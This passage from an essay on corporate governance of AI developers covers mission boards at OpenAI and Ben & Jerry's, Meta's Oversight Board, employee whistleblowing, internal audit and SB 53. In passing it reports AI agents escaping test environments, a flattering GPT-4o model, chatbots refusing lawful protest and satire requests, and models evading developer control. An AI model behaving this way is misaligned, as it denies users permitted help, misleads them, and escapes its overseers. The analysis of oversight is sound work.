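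The two sides managed their conflicts in private for two decades. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to management's proposal to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open. But in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board did not want its ice cream sold in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law prevented the licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the West Bank.

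The decision set off boycotts of Unilever and lawsuits in Israel and the United States. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. In June 2022, Unilever settled the licensee's lawsuit by giving him the rights he needed to run the Israeli business permanently. The directors had wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but they could no longer do so by withholding a licence.

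The directors sued and won some concessions, including a promise that Unilever would buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. They sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored their statements, which Unilever denied. In 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum then introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees.

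A federal judge dismissed most of the Ben & Jerry's directors' case in August 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules. Mission directors therefore need both a right to choose their successors and a way to enforce that right when the owner changes the rules.

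Cohen and Magnum, the brand's new owner, disagree about how much of Ben & Jerry's mission remains. Cohen accuses Magnum of stopping the brand from criticising Donald Trump, while Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). After the ruling, Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

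### How far the two failures can be generalised

It is hard to say how much the Ben & Jerry's board cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he had also led a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

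The danger to OpenAI's investors was serious but brief, as the company's $80 billion valuation in February 2024 shows. It is harder to judge whether Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway, and nobody knows how the company would have behaved if the old board had kept Altman and continued to distrust him.

If WilmerHale is right about the directors' motives, the OpenAI crisis was not really a clash between mission and profit. Fried and Reiter reply that, whatever the motive, investors suffered and the directors' plan backfired. That is a sensible answer for someone deciding whether to buy shares. But a regulator who wants to know whether mission directors can protect the public needs to know more, because a board that used its power badly might have used it better with a proper inquiry.

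Ben & Jerry's had a very different mission from an AI company's. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the Israel decision went beyond the historical social mission that the merger agreement protected, and that it was hardly "nonpartisan", as the company's charter required. If so, the directors exceeded their mandate, and the case is not an argument against giving directors one. However, the Ben & Jerry's documents listed eleven social priorities, and the directors still strayed from them. OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity" gives a future board much more room to do the same.

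Fried discloses on the title page that he has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts he writes about, but he does not say which one or who hired him. The paper cites court filings from both sides, so readers can check its facts, but its tone is harsher towards the Ben & Jerry's directors than towards Unilever. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Fried and Reiter found three companies, one of which, Anthropic, has had no public crisis, and they accept that such arrangements might work well for decades.

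*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a student article in a New York University law journal, views the Ben & Jerry's story more favourably. It finds that the independent directors' control of the board was "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission, and far more effective than contractual promises about how Unilever would behave. But the article appeared in spring 2025, before Magnum's term limit emptied the board, so its conclusion now looks too optimistic. Still, the arrangement lasted 25 years, longer than any AI company has existed in its present form.

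A board's power to dismiss the chief executive may still be useful, even though one dismissal failed. WilmerHale criticised how OpenAI's directors acted, and a better-prepared board could avoid those mistakes. The power may also influence a chief executive who never faces dismissal, because he knows he could lose his job for concealing something. This effect has probably been weaker at OpenAI since 2023, because people there saw staff and investors reverse the board's decision.

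Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current directors to repeat the episode soon. The company presumably chose them partly because they would behave differently, and they know that engineers can take an abandoned project to a competitor. For now, the directors seem more likely to fail by doing too little. Fried and Reiter thought an open crisis was less likely at Anthropic because investors could end the trust, but that this power also made the trustees more likely to yield. They wrote this before Anthropic's listing changed who holds the votes.

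### Companies controlled by foundations

Many successful companies answer to a foundation or a trust without such fights. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, has public shareholders, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of its directors. A charitable trust holds about 80 percent of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income to support a school.

Fried and Reiter think these companies avoid severe conflict because the controller and the other investors want much the same thing. The first of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives is to give the company a stable basis for its business. The other three are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, and all three depend on money from the company. Hershey's trustees have a legal duty to keep the school funded, and they would breach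 it by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit.

| Arrangement | Examples | Main source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation or trust controls the company and spends its share of the profits on good causes | Novo Nordisk, Hershey | Little, because the good causes need the profits |
| A foundation or trust controls the company, which has no outside investors | Bosch, Mozilla, Patagonia | None with investors, but the company cannot sell shares to them to raise money |
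| Mission directors or trustees can override outside investors | Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, Anthropic | The mission may require the company to give up profit |

The controller's interests do not perfectly match the investors'. Fried and Reiter cite research on Hershey which found that the trustees' own preferences also affect how they use their control. But they also cite the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who conclude that Novo Nordisk maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do.

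Foundation control is better at countering investors' impatience than at preventing harm to outsiders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation shields the company from takeovers and activist investors who want quick returns, so managers can accept a costly delay that protects the business over 20 years. But if a product were profitable and harmed only outsiders, a foundation funded by dividends would have much the same financial reason to keep selling it as any other owner.

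OpenAI's Foundation falls somewhere between these models, because it has a duty to humanity but also gains from its stake in the company. A larger stake would make another open fight less likely, but partly because the Foundation would be more reluctant to give up profit.

### What mission directors need

Mission directors need information that does not come through the chief executive. According to press accounts that Fried and Reiter cite, OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year before the board dismissed Altman, yet the board acted without a full inquiry. The board may have thought it needed secrecy because a chief executive who hears of an investigation can rally his supporters. A board with regular access to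 staff and records could gather evidence without signalling that it planned to dismiss anyone.

Mission directors also need enough employees on their side to keep the company running. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to choose its chief executive, but they would have had very little left to run if 700 people had gone to Microsoft. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to describe an "evil coup". The directors had no comparable campaign. Winning staff over is harder when many of them own shares, and even a director may have a lot of money at stake. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his holding was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

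Dependence on a single partner makes both problems worse. Microsoft, already OpenAI's investor and supplier, also became a possible employer for the whole staff over that weekend. The Ben & Jerry's directors depended even more on Unilever, the company they were supposed to restrain. In 2022 they accused it of refusing to pay them and of withholding money meant for charity, so Unilever could put pressure on them personally. A board with several funders can more easily survive losing one, but this helps less when the funders agree. In 2023, Thrive Capital and other investors wanted Altman back as much as Microsoft did.

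Finally, mission directors have to be able to explain themselves in public. WilmerHale found that the OpenAI board's announcement accurately described its reasons, but the announcement made an accusation without giving examples, and it persuaded few employees. Six months later, Toner and McCauley published an article on the need for outside regulation of AI companies, but they did not testify about the dismissal until 2026. The Ben & Jerry's directors did not control their own announcement. The chief executive appointed by Unilever added a line saying that the brand would stay in Israel, and the board had to send its objection to NBC.

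Giving reasons is risky because an accusation against a named person may lead to a lawsuit, and details of a dangerous model may help people misuse it. Some decisions are also easier to explain than others. A board that halts a release can publish a summary of the test result that worried it, but OpenAI's directors accused a popular chief executive of a pattern of deception, which is much harder to prove in a press release.

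## What can an outside oversight board achieve?

An outside oversight board reviews particular decisions or gives advice, but it does not govern the company as a board of directors does. Its members hold no position in the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not an outside body in this sense, because it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Outsiders can be more independent than directors because they don't have to own shares or work with management every day. They can also publish their reasons, which OpenAI's directors did badly in 2023. The fullest trial of outside oversight is Meta's Oversight Board, which has reviewed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020.

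### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's failures over hate speech in Myanmar. Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals process can ask the Board to review a decision about a post. Meta can also refer cases, and the Board chooses which to hear. According to the Oversight Board (2024), Meta must carry out the Board's rulings unless doing so could break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

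Those rulings apply to particular posts. On Meta's general rules, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer in public but may reject. Even the rulings depend on Meta's promise to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, observes that the rulings "technically bind no one", because no law gives the Board authority. The Board says Meta has kept its promise so far.

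Meta cannot fire Board members, and its current and former employees and employees' spouses cannot join. Meta chose many of the first members, but a founding member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the Board now does its own recruiting. It had 20 members in July 2026.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust. It promised $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million. Meta cannot take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the Board's work.

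### From single posts to general rules

The Board has decided more than 200 cases in a little over five years, out of millions of requests. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that a decision can take months and that the Board has received more than $280 million. If it had spent all of that on 200 decisions, each would have cost about $1.4 million, which is far too much to spend on correcting an individual mistake.

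The Board does more good when a case exposes a fault that affects many other posts. In 2022, it reviewed Meta's removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, so Meta's software deleted it whenever anyone posted it. The Board urged Meta to check images whose removals were often overturned on appeal, and Meta set up a team to manage the banks better.

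Some of the effects are measurable. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, describes a case about an Iranian protest slogan that can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". After Meta agreed to allow the slogan during the protests, Instagram posts containing it rose 29 percent across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also adopted the board's recommendation to offer people a short lesson instead of a penalty for a first minor violation, and nearly 3 million users started the lesson in three months.

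The Board says that Meta has implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two Board members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), more cautiously says that Meta adopted these recommendations "either whole or in part". The difference matters because partial adoption can leave out some of what the Board asked for. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the results. The five-year review lists a new framework for handling election content among the Board's achievements, but in October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no figures showing whether its enforcement worked.

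The percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight. A company could accept 225 cheap recommendations out of 300, reject the 75 that would cost it money, and still score 75 percent. There is no evidence that Meta has done this systematically, but the score cannot rule it out.

The Board has no binding power over the commercial error that Harari describes. It can order Meta to remove a hateful post, but not to stop using engagement to decide which posts people see.

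### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules against hate speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that Meta removed protections for immigrants and LGBTQ users, and decided to act on many kinds of violation only after a user reported them. Meta had sometimes asked the Board for advice on major policy changes, but did not consult it on these.

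Three months later, the Board criticised the changes as "announced hastily", as TheWrap reported, and said Meta had published nothing about any prior review of their effects on human rights. Meta did not return to its old approach. In March 2026, the Board advised on expanding Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, beyond the United States. It warned of significant risks but neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

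It is debatable whether the new rules were an error. Zuckerberg said Meta was making too many mistakes and censoring too much, and the Board had spent years telling Meta to restore wrongly deleted posts. The way he made the decision is a clearer failure of oversight. Meta had created the Board because, in Zuckerberg's words, it "should not make so many important decisions" about speech on its own, yet it made its largest change in years without asking the Board. The Board could publish its objections but had no power to delay the change.

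### Who pays after 2028?

The trust protects money that Meta has already paid, but Meta decides whether to pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, later announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough to keep the Board running through 2028 and would continue to refer cases and answer recommendations. He did not say how much Meta would pay.

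Meta has encouraged the Board to find other funders, and AI companies are the likeliest. The Board would like to work for them too, and a source told Engadget that some had privately signalled interest. But Meta must first agree to change the Board's legal documents, and by April it had not done so. Board members know confidential details of Meta's systems, and Meta now competes with the companies they would advise.

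These negotiations could make members more cautious, although the Board's recent statements show little sign of it. In September 2026, the Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026).

### Two bodies that Google closed

Google's outside council on AI ethics lasted nine days. The company announced it on March 26, 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council on April 4, before it had met, and said the council could not work as intended. Because Google had picked every member, the employees who objected to James were also objecting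 to Google, and cancelling the council was the easiest way to settle the dispute.

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, appointed independent reviewers in 2016 to examine its work with British hospitals. One London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The reviewers could hire their own experts, and they published a report each year. In June 2018, they called on DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its links with Alphabet.

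In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it disbanded its panel of independent reviewers. It said the panel suited a British unit but probably not a global one. This explanation may have been sincere, since Google was combining its health projects. But patients had the most reason to want independent reviewers when Google took over the work. A panel that belongs to one part of a company can disappear in an ordinary reorganisation, even if nobody objects to its findings.

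Meta's Board survived a much larger disagreement in 2025. Its trust probably helped, because Meta could not have recovered the money by closing it.

### A similar board for AI models

The main advocates of an oversight board for AI are members of Meta's Oversight Board, who have an obvious interest in seeing other companies copy it. Yoshino and Lemos propose that frontier developers set up bodies with irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed terms and could be removed early only for good cause. Each body would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond to both kinds. Nossel, another member of Meta's board, argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* for outside oversight of the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave.

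The Board has already tried this kind of work. In July 2026, it published a test of ten models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Its researchers accessed the models from Australia and asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about various governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found the models significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. Some refusals cited local laws that did not apply in Australia. The Board found this without access to the companies' records, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies' policies.

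A chatbot's refusals are well suited to case-by-case review by an outside board. If a chatbot declines to write a flyer for a lawful protest, the board can read the exchange, repeat the request and compare the answer with the developer's published rules. The user usually loses little by waiting for a ruling, which could help many people with similar requests.

A chatbot's wrongful refusal is harder to remedy than a wrongly removed post, which Meta can restore. A chatbot writes a new answer each time and may refuse a request once but accept it another time. A board would have to set a standard, such as refusing less than 1 percent of requests for lawful protest flyers, and then check whether the developer had met it.

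Complaints would also give such a board a lopsided view, because people notice when a chatbot refuses to help them, but the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan never sees the conversation. A board that heard only complaints might push developers towards fewer refusals, which their sales departments often want too.

An oversight board is poorly suited to reviewing decisions to train or release a model. The evidence consists of confidential test results, some too dangerous to publish. There is no complainant before a launch, and a ruling that takes months might arrive after the company has replaced the model. Meta's Board can learn about millions of decisions from a few typical ones, but a developer makes only a few major releases a year, and one mistake could be irreversible. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters, two of which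 concentrate instead on outside evaluators, who test the models themselves.

| Decision | Evidence a board would need | Does case-by-case review suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a lawful request | The conversation and the published rules | Yes, with repeated tests to check the remedy |
| Banning a user | The user's messages and the company's reasons | Yes, if the board acts quickly |
| Setting a usage rule, for example on political satire | The rule and examples of its effects | Yes, usually as advice |
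| Releasing a model | Confidential tests of its abilities and safeguards | Rarely before the launch, but a board could review the decision later |
| Starting a training run | Forecasts of what the model will be able to do | No |

A later review could still be useful. Anthropic's promise to delay, for instance, applies only if it has enough of a lead over its rivals, and the company judges for itself whether it does. An outside board could examine the records six months later and say whether the judgement was reasonable. The review would come too late to stop the release, but executives who expected it might keep better records and take more care.

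### Money, cases, access and replies

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists five things a company must decide: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, whether its decisions are binding, and its resources. The history of the three bodies suggests more specific requirements.

An AI oversight board needs money that the company can't take back or stop paying. If the board cost $40 million a year, an endowment that paid out 4 percent annually would have to be $1 billion, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's valuation in June 2026. The founding member who wrote in Just Security prefers a fund paid for by the whole industry, so that no single company could threaten the board's budget.

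The board also has to choose its own cases. When Meta referred fewer cases to its Oversight Board, the Board could keep working because users continued to appeal. But its remit limited which appeals it could hear. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reports that until the end of 2025, users could appeal decisions on posts but not penalties on their accounts. An AI board should be able to open an inquiry without a complaint, since the people harmed may not know that a model was involved. The founding member likewise argues that a body that waits for individual cases is too slow for AI.

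Choosing a case achieves little if the company withholds the records. Meta's Board admits that it never gets as much access as it would like. In October 2026, its co-chairs were still unclear about why Meta had not included the No Kings protest movement's accounts on a list that guarantees human review before a serious penalty. An AI board would need conversation logs, the model's standing instructions and relevant test results. It would also need strict confidentiality rules, especially if it served several competitors.

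Finally, the company should have to reply by a deadline, give reasons and report later on what it did. Meta's duty to reply makes a refusal visible, but refusing does the company little harm if users and advertisers do not care. The founding member suggests that the Board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders. At Meta, any action would still depend on Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. Reporting to directors could work better at OpenAI or Anthropic, where it would give mission directors a source of information other than management.

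## Can employees report problems and be heard?

Mission directors and oversight boards can act only on problems they know about. An AI company's staff usually see those problems first, but their warnings usually have to get past managers, safety teams and executives before they reach the board.

Commercial pressure can stop a report of a problem at any of these points. The tester may own shares that would lose value, or may have signed a confidentiality agreement so broad that she isn't sure whom she may tell. Her manager may have a launch date to meet, which is reportedly why OpenAI's managers disregarded warnings about poor monitoring in 2026. A safety team may agree with her but lack the authority to act, like the testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o. An executive who briefs the board can leave the problem out.

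### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet, even though people who have just left a company should find it easiest to speak, because nobody can fire them. They had to promise never to criticise the company, or they could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this on May 17, 2024. She adds that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog.

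When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its exit agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Under the agreement, a former employee who criticised OpenAI could lose the full value of her shares, whereas an employee who reports a fault and delays a launch might lose a few percent.

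Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then obtained company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo, Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the papers containing the clause. A termination letter quoted in Lakhani (2024) gave employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their stake, and Gizmodo reports that some had only a week.

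Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have signed papers without reading them, in which case he did not know how the company was silencing its critics. If he did know, his apology was false.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from their promise. Its defence that it had never taken anyone's equity is weak, because a threat can work without being carried out. One of its leaders said that staff had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but OpenAI made the change only after a journalist had published the story.

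### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in New York Post, 2024). They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to stop punishing it by withholding vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

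Access to all three would make a report harder to block. An employee who thinks the board will side with the chief executive could go to a regulator instead. A confidential report to a regulator would also meet a fair objection to open criticism, that publishing details of a dangerous model might help someone misuse it.

Some of the signers also accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times interview in which Kokotajlo said that people at the company were "recklessly racing to be the first there". Wanting to be first differs somewhat from wanting profit, but either could lead a manager to ignore a warning.

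Former employees have spoken more freely since then. In April 2025, 12 of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a neutral witness. Two months later, two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts. Nolan (2025) describes the collection as questioning OpenAI's commitment to safe development.

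Current employees still have more to lose. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, point out that hardly anyone could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Her colleagues cannot tell whether it was, so some may keep quiet even if OpenAI is telling the truth.

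### Internal audit

Internal audit depends less on individual courage, because auditors look for problems as part of their job. The three-lines model is the usual way to explain their place in a company. In an AI company, the first line would be the researchers, engineers and product managers who train, test and release models. The second line would be the safety, security and compliance staff who set rules for that work and monitor it. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check the other two and report to the board.

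Suppose a company requires staff to tell the head of testing whenever an agent escapes. Engineers log each escape, and the safety team checks that the reports arrive. An auditor searches a sample of test records from the past three months for escapes and counts how many were reported to the head of testing. A search like this at OpenAI in June 2026 might have alerted the people in charge of testing to the agents' message board.

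Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three areas that auditors at a frontier developer could examine. The first is the models themselves, for example whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what a model really does. This examines the danger most directly, but it needs scarce specialists and the findings soon go out of date. The second is the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. The third is governance, including whether warnings reach the people with power to act.

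Governance audits are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss problems at a company that is well run only on paper. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software, and hackers used them.

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. Outsiders add expertise and credibility, while the most sensitive files can stay with the company's own auditors. A purely internal team might seem to be "marking one's own homework", especially if it recruits safety staff who then review controls they recently designed.

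Timing is a harder problem because companies usually audit high-risk areas only once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. A company at that pace would release three models between audits. Rapid reviews take six to eight weeks and give less certainty, and frequent audits take safety staff away from their other work.

Internal auditors are employees too, and one who holds the same shares as the engineers has the same financial reason to avoid delaying a launch. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors need protection from incentives tied to developing or releasing models, which probably means paying them mostly in cash. They also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett's concern about independence in companies led by their founders. An auditor at Meta could report serious problems to the board, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes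 that elect it.

Internal audit is standard at listed companies, such as Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic, but auditors who check the accounts do not necessarily check the safety tests. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone inside or outside frontier developers was giving assurance about their company-wide controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, may change this. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must give the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can decide whether internal auditors do this work.

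### What California's law protects

An employee who can't get a problem fixed inside the company may report it to the authorities, and whistleblower laws are supposed to protect her from retaliation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for AI developers.

California law gives different employees different rights. Any employee in the state can report a breach of the law, and SB 53 widened what counts as a breach by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company's failure to follow its own framework can therefore be a reportable breach, but employees have less to report if the company weakens the framework.

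SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear how broadly courts will read this definition. It might cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

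The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A tester's fear that an escaped agent could disable one hospital's computers and kill ten patients does not meet this threshold. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

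SB 53 does not protect contractors, which is a serious gap because developers often hire them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The law also applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI said that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that level, and that only OpenAI also had the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

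A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The text of the law on FindLaw requires the company to send the person who made a report a monthly update on what it has done about it. The company must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. This allows bad news to reach them even if a manager would rather not pass it on. But a company may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report, particularly if only a few people knew about the problem.

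If a company punishes a covered employee and she sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This rule would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive, where only the company knows its reasons. However, harm to children from a chatbot is not on the law's list of catastrophic risks, so an executive in her position would be protected only if she had reported a breach of some law.

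The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, about half a percent of the stake that Kokotajlo risked. A lawsuit could cost the company more, since an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. They work reasonably well for fraud, which is already a crime when an accountant discovers it, but badly for AI, because a tester may see a danger before any harm has occurred and before lawmakers have decided what to forbid.

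Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the Hugging Face incident. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. She would have been reporting a badly secured test, which might not have been illegal even if the break-in was. A federal law protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it doesn't cover employees of private companies.

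The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend this standard to people who work on AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. An employee could report such a danger, or a breach of the law, to Congress, the Justice Department or her manager. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back with double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle these disputes in private arbitration.

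More than a year later, in June 2026, the bill was still with the Senate committee that first received it. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons then proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, Californian employees could lose some state protection before they gained any federal protection.

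The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive covers many more people. Koivula and Koch list contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. A whistleblower can go straight to the authorities without first telling the company, and can go public if the authorities fail to respond in time or the danger is imminent.

The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, which since August 2, 2026, have included breaches of the EU's AI Act. This narrows the gap because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage dangers, so an employee can report, for instance, inadequate cybersecurity around such a model. Koivula and Koch say it remains unclear whether the protection extends to risks from models used only internally, as OpenAI's agents were when they caused trouble.

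| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | No | Yes; for AI Act breaches, since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees; the defence bill amendment adds contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones, and only for covered employees | Any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | No |
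| Where to report | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager | The company, the authorities or, in some cases, the public |

The directive will not help most employees of American developers much, because it applies to working relationships under EU law. A tester in San Francisco can still write to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from anyone with a professional connection to a developer, and officials can ask the tester follow-up questions without learning her identity. If her employer identifies her, however, she may have to rely on American law for protection.

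An employee who reports a problem also can't be sure that anyone will act on it. The AI Office has had the power to investigate and punish developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". In California, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous practice is lawful.

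### Would rewards help?

Whistleblower protections at best leave an employee no worse off, and she may still struggle to find another job in a small industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, also pays informants a share of the penalties in large cases. Koivula and Koch report that its programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since it began in 2010.

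That is a good sign that insiders' reports can be useful, but it does not show how much the rewards contributed. Some informants would have come forward without them, and the total leaves out the cost of sorting through bad tips.

The SEC's model would also be hard to apply to AI. It depends on a broken law and a large penalty, and AI safety warnings often involve neither. The maximum fine for breaking SB 53's other rules is $1 million per violation. Even if California gave an informant 30 percent of that, she would get $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million Kokotajlo stood to lose. A reward large enough to matter would require either much bigger fines or public money.

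Lawmakers tend to make such changes after a disaster. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, Congress strengthened protection for financial whistleblowers after the collapse of the energy company Enron and again after the 2008 financial crisis.

### When software passes on the warning

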